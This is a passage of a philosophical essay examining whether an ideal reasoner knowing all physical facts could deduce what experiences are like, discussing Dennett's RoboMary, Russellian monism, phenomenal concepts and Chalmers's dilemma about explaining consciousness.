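In *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), Stoljar defends the "ignorance hypothesis" that we are ignorant of some type of non-experiential truth that bears on experience. He imagines slugs that live on a mosaic with only two kinds of tile, triangles and pieces of pie. The slugs have one sense that detects triangles and another that detects whole circles, but none that detects pieces of pie. Their philosophers notice that all the triangles could be the same even if there were no circles, and conclude that circles must be a basic ingredient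 of the world. They are right that nobody could deduce the circles from the triangles, but wrong that circles are basic, because every circle on the mosaic consists of pieces of pie.

If we are like the slugs, zombies seem possible to us only because we leave something out when we imagine them. We can suspect this without knowing what we leave out, and the history of science gives us some reason for modesty. But we believe the story about the slugs because we can see the pieces of pie and how they fit together. Nobody has described a fact about the brain that relates to pain as a piece of pie relates to a circle. The hypothesis therefore weakens the case against deduction but doesn't show that a deduction exists.

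In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter states the principle that no collection of non-experiential truths entails any experiential truth a priori, which would defeat Stoljar's hypothesis. A slug might find it just as obvious that no collection of truths about other shapes could entail a truth about circles, and it would be wrong. But circles and pieces of pie are both shapes, and we would need a reason to think that experience and the missing facts are similarly related.

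### What has the structure?

Russellian monists think the missing facts concern what mass and charge are in themselves. Alter and Pereboom call the special intrinsic properties that underlie what physics describes "quiddities." These properties underlie mass and charge somewhat as the bonds between a glass's molecules underlie its fragility, which is only a tendency to break. Russellian monists hold that quiddities at least partly constitute consciousness. In one well-known version, which Alter and Nagasawa describe in *What is Russellian Monism?*, quiddities are phenomenal properties.

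Russellian monism is attractive because it connects two puzzles. Physics seems to leave out what has the structure it describes, and experience seems to be something real that structure leaves out. If quiddities account for experience, then experience plays a causal role, because it belongs to the things whose effects physics describes. The view also explains why we can imagine zombie Ruth, because we can imagine the structure of her brain with different quiddities or with none. Alter, who defends the structure-and-dynamics argument, develops it toward Russellian monism in his 2023 book *The Matter of Consciousness*. Alter and Pereboom add that Russellian monists don't have to hold that physics describes *only* structure.

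But experiments could detect a quiddity only through its effects, which physics already describes. So the evidence for the view is mostly that it would solve certain problems.

Suppose the superintelligence learned the missing facts. If Stoljar is right, it could deduce Ruth's experience from them, much as a slug that learned about pieces of pie could deduce the circles. If the quiddities are phenomenal, the new facts would already include the existence of experience, but the superintelligence would still have to work out how the simple experiences of countless particles make up Ruth's single experience of blue. Russellian monists have no agreed account of this. If the quiddities are neither phenomenal nor structural, the deduction succeeds only if Cutter's principle is false.

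Whether any of this would count as deducing experience from *physics* depends on what P includes. Chalmers and Jackson limit P to what a completed physics could state, which excludes quiddities. Someone who counts every fact about the nature of matter as physical would include facts about quiddities, so the superintelligence would have those facts from the start. But it may not be able to understand them from a written record if the only way to grasp what a quiddity is like is to have it.

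## Could a perfect reasoner work out what an experience is like, or produce it in itself?

A perfect reasoner that could rebuild itself could probably give itself an experience of blue, as long as it used materials that can support experience. It would then learn what blue is like by having the experience, as anyone can learn how a cake tastes by eating a slice, but it would not have deduced it. It is less clear whether the reasoner could work out what blue is like without having the experience, as a good enough chemist might be able to deduce the cake's taste from the recipe.

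### The blue banana

Daniel Dennett argued that complete physical knowledge would be enough to work out what an experience is like. In his 1991 story, Mary is shown a blue banana and isn't fooled, because she had already written down exactly what a yellow or a blue object would do to her nervous system, so she knew what thoughts each would give her.

In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett (2005) says he meant this as a story in which Mary had worked out exactly how blue would look to her before she saw it. He jokes that her proof for red took 4,765 steps, and that green then needed only a 300-step lemma. The story is easy to misread as one about identification, in which Mary recognises blue by its effects on her but is still astonished by how it looks.

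Dennett offers no such proof, but he argues that nobody has shown there isn't one, and that Jackson supported his own ending to Mary's story only by calling it obvious. The philosophers George Graham and Terence Horgan make a similar appeal in their story of Mary's daughter, Mary Mary, who believes a physicalist theory that implies she should expect no surprise when she first sees colours. They say that surely she would be surprised and delighted. Dennett replies that "surely" tends to appear where an argument is missing.

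William Lycan argued to Dennett that nobody could derive what seeing blue is like from impersonal scientific information. His reason is that it is very hard to put into words, and we end up saying that it is like *this*. Dennett answers that "very hard" is not "impossible". He says a few words are enough to prepare someone who has never seen or touched a triangle for their first one, and novelists can convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand. He asks why a few billion words couldn't convey red to a reader as capable as Mary.

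The comparison helps him less than he thinks. Someone who is given a description of a triangle already knows what lines and corners are, and the novelist's readers have seen moonlight. Mary has no colour experience for a description of red to build on, and a longer description doesn't obviously help. Still, our failure to describe red is poor evidence about what an ideal reasoner could do. The structure-and-dynamics argument would show that no proof is possible, but Dennett rejects its premise that there is more to experience than structure and function.

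### RoboMary

Dennett then tries to show how this might be done, using a robot called RoboMary. RoboMary is a standard Mark 19 robot with hardware for colour vision but black-and-white cameras. Mark 19s store the colour of each point in their visual field as a number, using a code that covers a million shades. RoboMary learns this code and everything else about how other Mark 19s respond to colours.

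Next she writes software that colours in the pictures from her cameras. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual numbers for ripe bananas and inserts them in the right pixels. She compares the numbers with those in ordinary Mark 19s looking at the same things, and corrects any errors. When her colour cameras arrive, she switches off the software, opens her eyes and notices no difference, so she has to check that the new cameras are in place.

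One could object that RoboMary simply gave herself colour experiences early, as Mary might by rubbing her closed eyes until she saw coloured spots. Dennett replies that RoboMary is only using her imagination, which Mary may do too. Suppose Mary daydreams for hours, discovers what red looks like, and proves it by picking the red circle out of three differently coloured ones. We could say that she figured out what red looks like without experiencing it, or that imagining red already counts as experiencing it. But Dennett thinks that if anything that counts as knowing what red is like must also count as an experience of red, philosophers have spent a lot of time on a "relatively trivial definitional issue".

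His second version removes the shortcut by having a security program lock RoboMary's colour system so that it can hold only shades of grey. She therefore builds a model of herself in spare memory and calculates, from the outside, how she would react to every possible colour. When she looks at a tomato, she sees it in grey and enters what Dennett calls state A, which includes everything the sight leads her to think and do. Her model isn't locked, so it enters state B, the one she would have been in if she had seen the tomato in colour. RoboMary finds all the differences between A and B and adjusts herself until she is in B.

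State B consists of the dispositions that an experience of red would have left her with, such as being ready to recognise the colour again. It doesn't include the experience itself. Dennett illustrates this with Swamp Mary. A bolt of lightning happens to rearrange her brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have produced. She has never experienced red, but her first red rose seems familiar. Torin Alter, who defends the knowledge argument, accepts in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* that somebody could know what it is like to see red without ever having had a colour experience.

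Many people will say that robots don't have experiences. Dennett thinks they are assuming that physicalism is false, because in his view we are robots too, made of smaller robots. But a physicalist can consistently believe that brain tissue has experiences and that a robot's circuits don't.

### What did RoboMary deduce?

To refute Jackson, Dennett needs RoboMary to learn what red is like by reasoning alone. She works out a description of state B, the state that seeing red would normally put her in, and then puts herself into it. Critics such as Alter object that putting oneself into a state is different from deducing what one knows in that state. A chemist might work out which drug would leave her with a lifelike memory of the taste of mango, and then take it. She would then know the taste, but she would have deduced only which drug to take.

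Suppose we stop RoboMary just before she adjusts herself. She has a complete description of B and knows how to put herself into it. If she already knows what red is like, she doesn't need the adjustment, and Dennett should be able to tell the story without it. If she doesn't, she learns it from the adjustment.

Dennett could reply that all reasoning changes the reasoner. A mathematician who proves a theorem also ends up in a new brain state, but she has still deduced the theorem. RoboMary also differs from Swamp Mary because she has calculated that B is the right state to be in, which gives her a reason to trust it.

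This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Each line of a proof gives the mathematician a reason to accept the next. RoboMary's calculations give her a reason to believe that normal Mark 19s enter state B when they see tomatoes. They don't give her a reason to believe that red is like *this* unless knowing what red is like is just having the dispositions in B. Functionalists, who think mental states consist in their causes and effects, can accept that condition, but Dennett's opponents don't.

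Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, reaches a similar diagnosis. He thinks Dennett's argument is flawed because of a problem fundamental to functionalism, not because it switches between two senses of "knows". In his view, the problem depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

The dispute is therefore only partly about whether to call RoboMary's adjustment "deduction". There is also disagreement about two questions that clearer wording wouldn't settle: whether there was anything about red that she still didn't know just before the adjustment, and whether two Mark 19s in exactly the same functional state could have different experiences.

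Alter points out that Dennett's RoboMary argument threatens everyone who believes in phenomenal properties that we can't conceptually reduce to physical or functional ones. A posteriori physicalists usually believe in such properties, so they have as much reason as dualists to resist the argument.

### Abilities a machine could install

If the ability hypothesis is right, RoboMary can gain something new from the adjustment without learning a new fact. Coleman's *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* explains the hypothesis with the example of Jill, who tastes wasabi for the first time. Afterwards, she can remember the taste, imagine it, and recognise it if somebody sneaks wasabi into her food. She can also imagine how chips with wasabi would taste and decide that she wouldn't like them. Lewis and Nemirow think that knowing what wasabi tastes like consists of having these abilities.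 D. H. Mellor thinks the ability to imagine the taste is enough.

Lewis compares knowing what an experience is like to knowing how to use chopsticks, and Mellor compares it to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Reading about bicycles doesn't teach anyone to ride one, but nobody concludes from this that bicycles involve non-physical facts. Some abilities do consist of information, such as the ability to open a bank vault, which requires only the combination. Lewis claims that knowing what an experience is like isn't that sort of ability.

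Coleman accepts, for the sake of argument, that Mary gains only abilities, but objects that this doesn't settle whether she learns a fact. Learning to ride a bicycle involves getting to know new feelings, such as the feeling of being about to fall and the feeling of being upright. Good riders go by these feelings without watching the horizon. Finding out what toppling feels like presumably teaches the cyclist a fact if finding out what red is like teaches Mary one, and not otherwise. So we have to decide whether Mary learns a fact before we can use the bicycle as evidence.

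Other critics say that somebody could know what an experience is like without having the abilities, or have the abilities without that knowledge. Coleman finds these objections less decisive, since defenders of the hypothesis can describe the cases differently. His own objection avoids this problem. It removes the main reason for thinking that Mary doesn't learn a fact, though it doesn't show that she does.

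A machine that knew all the facts and could rewrite itself could install the abilities directly, without practice. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, it would then have everything Mary gains. But this depends on what we count as an ability. If recognising red means only sorting things correctly, the machine could install that ability, but it wouldn't amount to what Mary gains. A phone can sort photographs by colour, and few people think it knows what red is like. If imagining red means producing something that feels a little like seeing it, the machine could install that ability only if it could have experiences.

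### Meeting the colour blue

On Conee's acquaintance hypothesis, Mary gets to know a quality and not a new fact. The phrase "knowing what it is like" is compatible with this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar distinguishes two readings, on which knowing what it is like to see red could mean knowing a fact that answers the question "What is it like to see red?" or knowing a type of experience. Conee could say that only the second kind of knowledge is new to Mary.

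But when Mary leaves her room, she seems able to answer the question as well. And acquaintance alone seems insufficient, since a baby who sees a red ball is presumably acquainted with red but may not know anything about it. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye argue that to know what it is like to see red, Mary must have propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case) that is related in the right way to her acquaintance with red. Acquaintance then explains why she could not know this inside the room, but it does not replace knowledge of facts in the way Conee wanted.

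Some philosophers think that having an experience automatically tells you what it is like. *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson, 2024) quotes several of them, including Philip Goff, who says that when you feel a pain, "you know how it feels". If they are right, a machine that can rewrite itself would only have to put itself into the relevant state to know what the experience is like. If the baby is a counterexample, the machine would also have to notice the state and form a thought about it, which should be easy for an ideal reasoner.

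The machine would have one advantage over Marianna, who had seen blue but didn't know which colour other people see in the sky. It would know which human brain state it had copied. If it copied state N from Ruth, it could label the result "what Ruth has when she looks at the sky". But the label would be right only if the same state comes with the same experience in Ruth and in the machine, and that assumption is a bridge hypothesis.

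On Conee's account, the superintelligence would rebuild itself only to experience the quality directly, while on Grzankowski and Tye's, it would have to rebuild itself to know what Ruth's experience is like at all.

### Reading a program and running it

Some commenters on the internet forum LessWrong compare Mary to someone who has all the data for a Pixar film but hasn't seen it, or who has a program's code but hasn't run it. Others answer that someone with Mary's powers could work out what the film is about and what the program does. Programmers already do this for simple programs, and a perfect reasoner could do it for any program we could give it. But nobody has ever deduced how something looks or feels from an objective description, even in a simple case.

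That contrast is the best point on either side, although someone who agrees with Dennett can say that even the simplest experience is too complicated for us to work out. The film example doesn't help much, because it raises the same question. A perfect reasoner could calculate the colour value of every pixel in every frame, and we would still disagree about whether it knew how the film looks.

Sóstai (2024), in *Modelling Qualia with Physical Computers*, tries to show that even a purely physical agent can learn something new from running a program. In his example, a camera sends an image to the agent through a filter whose program the agent doesn't know. If the program is complicated enough, the agent can't reliably predict whether the image will come out yellow, so the result surprises it. He supports this with the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no computer program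 can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He then adds time limits so that the argument applies to real machines.

Such limits don't explain why Mary is surprised. She already knows that the sky will be blue, so she can answer the question that Sóstai's agent can't. And a superintelligence with P would have the filter's program and as much time as it liked to work through it.

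There is also a difference between knowing about a state and being in it. An AI might have routines that start only when its camera detects red light. It could know everything about those routines before they ever ran, but the first red light would still put it into a new state. Similarly, Mary's brain would change when she left the room even if she had nothing left to learn, so we can't determine from the change alone whether she learns a fact.

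### Running Ruth

Calculating what a program does may sometimes require running it. If there is no shortcut, a reasoner that works out Ruth's next thought may have to go through the same steps as her brain. Phlebas, a LessWrong contributor, argues that this is how a superintelligence would find out about experience. It would run the computation that occurs in somebody's brain and notice that it had experiences exactly when the computation was running. It would conclude that the computation causes the experiences, and because it knows the same computation occurs in the person, it would be certain that the person has them too.

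Phlebas assumes that the experiences would belong to the superintelligence. But if it runs Ruth's computation as one program among many, the experiences might belong only to a simulated Ruth, and the superintelligence would have no more direct access to them than we have to the real Ruth's. Phlebas considers the worry that one part of a mind may not know what another part is doing, and replies that physical knowledge would face the same problem. The problem isn't quite the same, because one part of a mind can send another a complete description of a brain state, but it is disputed whether any description conveys what the state is like.

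The superintelligence could instead connect Ruth's computation to the rest of its mind. But Ruth is thinking about the sky, not about whether computations cause experiences. If the superintelligence thinks about that question while it runs her computation, it is no longer running exactly her computation, and if it waits until afterwards, it must rely on memory.

Suppose the superintelligence solves these problems and has an experience of blue whenever it runs the computation. Other commenters objected that it still couldn't be certain about Ruth's experience. Perhaps experience requires both the computation and some further fact, F, that is true of the superintelligence but not of her. Since F is true of the superintelligence whenever it runs the computation, it has never observed what happens without F.

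The difficulty shows up clearly in terms of probability. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the computation is enough for experience in anyone, and H2 the hypothesis that it is enough only together with F. Let E be the superintelligence's observation that it has experiences exactly when it runs the computation. Both hypotheses predict E with certainty, so

Pr(H1 | E) / Pr(H2 | E) = Pr(H1) / Pr(H2).

The observation may rule out many other hypotheses, but it doesn't change the relative probability of these two, and neither would repeating the test a million times. Any preference for H1 has to come from the reasoner's bridge prior, the probabilities it gave to such hypotheses before it had evidence.

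Phlebas conceded that the superintelligence couldn't rule out F, but thought it unfair to count this only against its knowledge of experience, since some strange non-physical fact might also mean that its supposedly perfect knowledge of physics was wrong. This objection would be fair if we were asking how confident the superintelligence should be. It may well be very confident that Ruth has experiences, since H1 is simpler. But we have stipulated that it knows P, and F is compatible with everything in P, so it can't deduce that F is irrelevant. Its confidence about Ruth would depend on having an experience itself and generalizing from that single case.

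### Simulating and instantiating

F could be a physical fact about what does the computing. The superintelligence could test some physical candidates for F by rebuilding itself from different materials and rerunning the computation, although it would still be testing only itself. It might also find that the computation produced no experience until it used the right material.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle distinguished simulating a process from producing it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave us drenched, because it reproduces the storm's formal structure without producing any rain. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, call this the distinction between simulation and instantiation. Searle thought a machine could think, but only if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He did not think running the right program would give it those powers.

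Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, gives a new reason for the same conclusion. He argues that continuous physical processes count as symbolic computation only when someone who already has experiences, whom he calls a mapmaker, divides the processes into a finite set of meaningful states. Since computation depends on an experiencing subject, he thinks it can't produce one.

This would apply to RoboMary. The numbers in her colour system are voltages, and on Lerchner's view they count as numbers only because an engineer decided which voltage stands for which number. Putting the numbers for red into the right pixels would then simulate seeing red without instantiating it. A body wouldn't help, as Bishop and Nasuto explain, because a robot's sensors turn light and pressure into digital states before the program processes them.

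But the voltages would affect one another in the same way whatever anybody called them, and RoboMary would still sort the ripe tomatoes from the green ones if all the engineers disappeared. A functionalist can say that experience depends on this pattern of causes and effects, which doesn't need anyone to interpret it. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, go further and treat computation itself as a real property of physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto reply that somebody has to choose where the mechanism ends and which differences between its states matter. That may be true, but people also choose where to draw the edge of a storm, and their choice doesn't change where the rain falls.

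The storm example is persuasive partly because we already know that rain is made of water. But a simulated calculator really adds. A simulation of Ruth would have experience if experience is like addition, but not if it is like rain. Lerchner's argument is meant to show that experience is like rain, but it works only if the causal pattern in a machine depends on an observer as much as the labels we give it do.

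One reply on LessWrong, *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, objects that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner can agree, because he doesn't require a conscious system to be biological. In his view, a conscious machine would owe its experiences to its physical makeup, not to the program it ran.

If he is right, a superintelligence could calculate the path of every particle in Ruth's brain without having any experience as a result. To find out what blue is like, it would have to build something with the right physical constitution and become part of it. If functionalists are right, the same calculation, done in enough detail, might produce an experience of blue. To remain without experiences, a reasoner would then have to predict Ruth by a method that follows the workings of her brain less closely.

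## Can a mind have our concepts of experience without having the experiences?

A mind that had never experienced blue could describe our concept of that experience and might be able to borrow it from other people. On the leading accounts, though, it couldn't have the concept in the way Ruth does. Ruth has a phenomenal concept, which one normally gets by having the experience it refers to. Many a posteriori physicalists use such concepts to explain why a superintelligence couldn't deduce Q from P even if everything is physical.

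### Marianna and the four slides

Nida-Rümelin's Marianna has seen colours but not yet the sky. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she looks at four slides (red, blue, green and yellow) and wonders which one matches what other people see in a cloudless sky. If she guesses the red one, she then believes, in one sense, that the sky looks red to other people, even though her friends told her long ago that it looks blue and she believed them.

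Nida-Rümelin explains this by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Marianna could learn what her friends told her without having a phenomenal concept. Her guess about the slides does require one, so she couldn't have made it in the black-and-white room. Seeing colours gives her new concepts, which let her ask questions and make mistakes that she couldn't before.

A superintelligence that knows P could believe what Marianna's friends told her without having a phenomenal concept. If it had also experienced blue, it could answer her remaining question by comparing its own state with Ruth's, given a bridge hypothesis that links the same state to the same experience in both.

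In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell argues that a suitably built agent would know a priori, without further evidence, which experiences go with which physical states. (Type-B physicalism is another name for a posteriori physicalism.) The imaginary agent has full general physical knowledge and phenomenal concepts, and its wiring lets it work out these links immediately.

One worry is that somebody could wire another agent to conclude just as quickly that Ruth's state N goes with yellow, so something has to make the first agent's conclusion knowledge rather than a lucky result of her design. Even if Yetter-Chappell is right, Yetter-Chappell's agent starts with phenomenal concepts, so the argument doesn't help a reasoner that has none. For a superintelligence, getting the concept of blue experience looks harder than matching it to other people's brains.

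### Recognising an experience

In 1990, the philosopher Brian Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, explains the idea with a cactus. A hiker who keeps seeing the same kind of cactus may learn to recognize it and think "one of those again" without knowing its name or any botany. A botanist might have a theoretical concept of the same plant, and the hiker could learn something new by discovering that the botanist was talking about "those".

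The hiker recognises the cactus by how it looks, but Loar thinks Ruth recognises her experience of blue without relying on any further appearance of the experience. On his account, her concept of the experience refers to a physical property because that property triggers the concept.

Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, add that phenomenal concepts are isolated. Our ordinary concept of red is connected with surfaces and lighting, so learning that a car is parked under a red lamp may change our minds about whether it is red. A phenomenal concept has no a priori connections of this kind with physical concepts, so however much physical information we have about someone, we can still think without contradiction that *this* experience might be missing.

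A reasoner that can't experience blue can't recognise the experience while having it, so it lacks Loar's concept. It is less clear whether a reasoner that could experience blue but never has also lacks the concept. The philosopher Paul Raymont cites evidence that people can recognise some types of visual experience the first time they have them. So before ever experiencing blue, a superintelligence might be able to give itself the ability to recognise the experience.

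Katalin Balog imagined people called Yogis, who can directly recognise some of their brain states even though these states don't feel like anything. A superintelligence without experiences might similarly be able to sort its own internal states without consulting a theory, and have isolated concepts for them.

Chalmers doubts that such concepts are much like ours. A Yogi who enters a new brain state learns little more than that this sort of state is this sort of state. Suppose Yogis call one of these states "flurg". Once they discover which brain state triggers their judgements about flurg, they have nothing further to ask about it. But we could know which brain state triggers our judgements about red experiences and still wonder about the nature of those experiences. If Chalmers is right, being able to recognise a state isn't enough to have a phenomenal concept of it.

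The superintelligence could describe Loar's concept without having it, because P includes what triggers the concept in Ruth, how it affects her other thoughts, and which inferences she doesn't draw.

### Quoting an experience

David Papineau proposed in 2002 that phenomenal concepts contain the experiences they refer to, much as quotation marks contain a word. These concepts have the form "the experience: ___", and a current or imagined experience fills the blank.

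Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) defends a similar account. It doesn't matter which neurons make up Ruth's thought about water, provided that the thought has the right causal connections with water. But when Ruth thinks about a pain she is having, the thought is about pain because the pain is part of it. Her thoughts about yesterday's pain, or somebody else's, depend on thoughts of this direct kind.

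A reasoner without experiences would have nothing to put in the blank. It could still describe the concept, including which brain state fills the blank when Ruth uses that concept. Similarly, you can know that a letter has a lock of someone's hair pinned to it without having any of the hair.

Some time after Mary sees her first rose, it seems she could truly think, "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it." But on the quotational account, her thought has to contain the experience or an imagined copy of it, so she would make the thought false by thinking it.

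In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau revises his account to deal with this problem by modelling phenomenal concepts on the concepts we use to think about things we perceive. If you see an unfamiliar bird in your garden, your brain stores a sensory template. The template reactivates when you see the bird again or imagine it, and you attach information to it, such as that the bird has a pleasant song. The template normally refers to whatever caused you to form it, even if you aren't very good at recognising that thing.

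A superintelligence could find Ruth's template for blue in her brain and build a similar one in itself. Papineau identifies conscious perceptual experiences with the activation of certain perceptual concepts. On his view, if the copy worked as Ruth's does, the superintelligence could store it without experiencing anything, but would have an experience whenever it used the copy to imagine blue.

(Other philosophers compare phenomenal concepts to words like "here" and "now".)

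### Borrowing the concept

We can have most concepts without knowing much about the things they refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether elms live longer, because other speakers settle what "elm" means. Derek Ball and Michael Tye argued in 2009 that concepts of experience work this way too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that before Mary leaves her room, she already has the concept of seeing red because she has dealt with people who use it, and that she uses the same concept after her release.

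If they are right, there are no phenomenal concepts of the kind a posteriori physicalists need, namely concepts that one can have only by having had the experience. Ball thinks this also undermines the knowledge argument, which he says depends on such concepts.

Before she leaves, Mary does seem able to wonder what she will later find out. Likewise, a superintelligence that talked to people and used "blue experience" to mean what they mean might be able to ask whether Ruth is having one. Borrowing the concept would let it understand Q well enough to ask whether Q is true, but wouldn't show it how to derive Q from P.

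Torin Alter replies that the important thing is to master a concept, that is, to have it without deferring to other speakers. On his view, while Mary is in her room she has the concept of seeing red only by deferring to others, and she masters it when she leaves. His allies can say that mastery requires the experience.

This is a good reply to Ball and Tye, but it explains little on its own. If mastering the concept of seeing red is just knowing what seeing red is like, then "Mary gained mastery" only means that she learned what it is like. Someone who has borrowed the concept of an elm can master it by reading enough botany. P includes the contents of every book about colour, so we still need to explain why a superintelligence couldn't master the concept of seeing red by reading them.

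### An old fact under a new concept

A posteriori physicalists answer that Mary needs a new concept to know the old fact in a new way. Similarly, someone may know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both names refer to Venus.

Physicalists who apply this to Mary usually hold that:

- the quality of her experience is a physical property;
- she can know what the experience is like only by using a phenomenal concept of it;
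- she can get that concept only by having the experience;
- physics can fully describe what it is to have the concept.

Venus has two names because people picked it out by two of its properties, its visibility in the morning and in the evening. If Mary's new concept also picks out her brain state by a further property, such as how it feels, then physicalists have to explain what that property is, and they can't call it non-physical without giving up their view. This is why it matters to Loar that the experience triggers the concept directly.

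The philosopher Philip Goff objects that Mary's new concept may reveal the nature of the experience. If that nature is physical, she already knew all about it in her room and should have had nothing left to learn. Balog answers that the concept does reveal what the experience is like, because it contains an instance of that experience, but doesn't reveal the experience *as* something physical. This answer is consistent, but it implies that Mary can know the complete nature of the experience and still have this much to find out about it.

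The reply may save physicalism, but as *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* points out, it concedes that P doesn't entail Q a priori. Physicalists hope instead to explain in physical terms why the deduction fails. If they succeed, the superintelligence would work out from P that humans have peculiar concepts, and that creatures with such concepts would find a gap between brains and experience whether or not there was one in nature.

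### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do this. Let C be the claim that people have whatever special feature a physicalist proposes, such as concepts that quote experiences. Let E describe our epistemic situation regarding consciousness, including whether our beliefs about it are true, how well justified they are, and whether they amount to substantial knowledge. The physicalist wants P to explain C, and C to explain E.

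Most a posteriori physicalists accept that zombie Ruth is conceivable. If we can conceive of zombie Ruth as lacking the special feature, then P doesn't explain why Ruth has it, for the same reason that P doesn't explain why Ruth has experiences. The explanatory gap then concerns Ruth's concepts instead of her experiences.

Physicalists can avoid this by describing the feature without mentioning experience. They might say that people apply certain concepts by introspection and these concepts have no a priori connections with physical ones. Zombie Ruth would have such concepts too. But then physicalists haven't explained what Ruth knows that her zombie doesn't.

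Chalmers supports this with the case of Zombie Mary, a zombie who, like Mary, leaves a black-and-white room. She gains the ability to sort red things together, and she can think "I am in this state now." But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she doesn't gain what Mary gains. Chalmers also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond what their brains do. He and the a posteriori physicalists would side with the one who says yes if the argument took place in our world, but in the zombie world the one who says no seems to be right.

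He summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. P without E is conceivable.
2. If so, then either P without C is conceivable or C without E is conceivable.
3. If P without C is conceivable, P doesn't explain C.
4. If C without E is conceivable, C doesn't explain E.
5. So either P doesn't explain C or C doesn't explain E.

The second premise is plausible because we can ask whether C is true in any world we conceive of that has P but not E, and either answer gives one of the two cases. The argument assumes that a good explanation would make it transparent why the thing explained is so, so that we couldn't coherently conceive of the explanation being true without the thing it explains. It doesn't assume that zombies are possible.

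Chalmers calls accounts "thick" if they could explain E but physics couldn't explain them, and "thin" if physics could explain them but they couldn't explain E. He thinks Loar's is thick, because Loar starts from experiences that present themselves to us directly. He thinks Papineau's quotational account is thin, and suggests looking at such accounts as an engineer would. Suppose you build a system that can embed its state N in a representation of the form "that state: N". If you replaced N with another state, M, that did the same job, you wouldn't expect the system to notice. It might know that it was in *that* state, but would have no substantial knowledge of what N was like in itself.

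### Three replies to the dilemma

Balog accepts a version of both horns. She says we can describe the same special feature in physical or phenomenal language. P explains the feature under its physical description, and the feature explains our epistemic situation under its phenomenal description. If both descriptions pick out one fact, the physicalist can still explain our epistemic situation in terms of P, even though nobody can reason from one description to the other.

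Chalmers anticipated a reply like this and calls it the most reasonable one for an a posteriori physicalist. But he says it doesn't support physicalism, because to accept it one must already believe that an explanatory gap needn't be a gap in nature. Balog answers that Chalmers has to assume the opposite. She thinks this is a stalemate, and that philosophers should compare the two views by their overall simplicity and explanatory power.

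I think Balog is right that the dilemma doesn't refute physicalism. But on her reply, the superintelligence could derive from P only the physical description of Ruth's concepts, not the phenomenal description that explains what Ruth knows. Balog says her strategy makes it clear why we can't explain experience physically, but by her own account it does so only for somebody who can already think about experiences in phenomenal terms.

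According to Chalmers, Papineau suggests that a silicon zombie would have knowledge analogous to ours. The objection that this knowledge amounts only to "I am in that state" is weaker against Papineau's revised account, which uses mental templates. A template refers to the same thing every time and collects information about it, whereas "that" can refer to something new each time we use it. But the engineer could replace the state that set up the template with another with the same function, and it isn't obvious that the system would know anything different.

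Papineau blames the impression of a gap on an intuition that dualism is true, and he thinks this intuition comes from a difference in how we think about pain and about nerve fibres. When we imagine pain, we feel something a little like it, but we don't when we think about nerve fibres, so we conclude that the description of the fibres has left the pain out. This is a plausible account of one way people could come to believe in dualism, but it doesn't explain what Mary learns.

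Carruthers and Veillet argue that zombies would share our epistemic situation after all. They compare Ruth and her zombie to Oscar and Twin Oscar, from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment. The lakes on Oscar's planet contain H2O, while those on Twin Oscar's contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes the same. When they say "water is refreshing," both are right, but about different liquids. Likewise, when zombie Ruth says "I am conscious," she is talking about states that play the same role in her as experiences do in Ruth, and she is right because she has those states. Zombie Mary learns as much as Mary does, but about these states rather than about experiences.

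Chalmers objects that when we conceive of a zombie, we imagine a being with nothing comparable to know about, rather than one whose different inner life gives it just as much to know about. Carruthers and Veillet agree that the zombie's states don't feel like anything, but reply that it can still have true and justified beliefs about them. They say that if Chalmers wants to count the feeling itself as part of our epistemic situation, he is expecting phenomenal concepts to explain experience, when physicalists introduced them only to explain why experience puzzles us.

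This seems fair as far as the puzzlement goes. But physicalists also introduced phenomenal concepts to explain what Mary learns, and that is hard to describe without mentioning how red looks to her.

Carruthers and Veillet's best argument concerns how a zombie would think about zombies. Zombie Chalmers has isolated concepts of his own states, so he can conceive of a physical duplicate who lacks "this", and he concludes that physics leaves something out. His isolated concepts can explain that conclusion, but experiences can't, because he has none. Since Chalmers has the same kind of concepts and reasons in the same way, Carruthers and Veillet infer that his concepts explain his conclusion too. They add that this explanation works even if the zombie's concepts refer to nothing, just as a child's belief in Santa can explain why he behaves well.

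The argument gives a superintelligence a good way to explain, from P alone, why people find zombies conceivable and write papers about them. Chalmers would say that it explains our beliefs but not our knowledge, and that it is therefore more useful to a priori physicalists, who think the gap is an illusion. The argument also suggests that a superintelligence without experiences could become puzzled in the same way we are. If it had isolated concepts of its own internal states, it might insist that no physical description captured them, and still not know what Ruth's experience of blue is like.

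## Is the missing knowledge only knowledge of who and where one is?

The missing knowledge is probably not just knowledge of who and where one is. A superintelligence that knew P could still fail to know who, where or when it is, and philosophers generally don't treat this as evidence of anything non-physical. Some physicalists hope to explain what Mary lacks in the same way, but she knows who and where she is and still doesn't know what red looks like.

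### A trail of sugar

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so he could tell them they were making a mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter, and he finally realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes realizing that he was the shopper with the torn sack. He already believed that this shopper was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and it explains why he stopped and straightened the sack.

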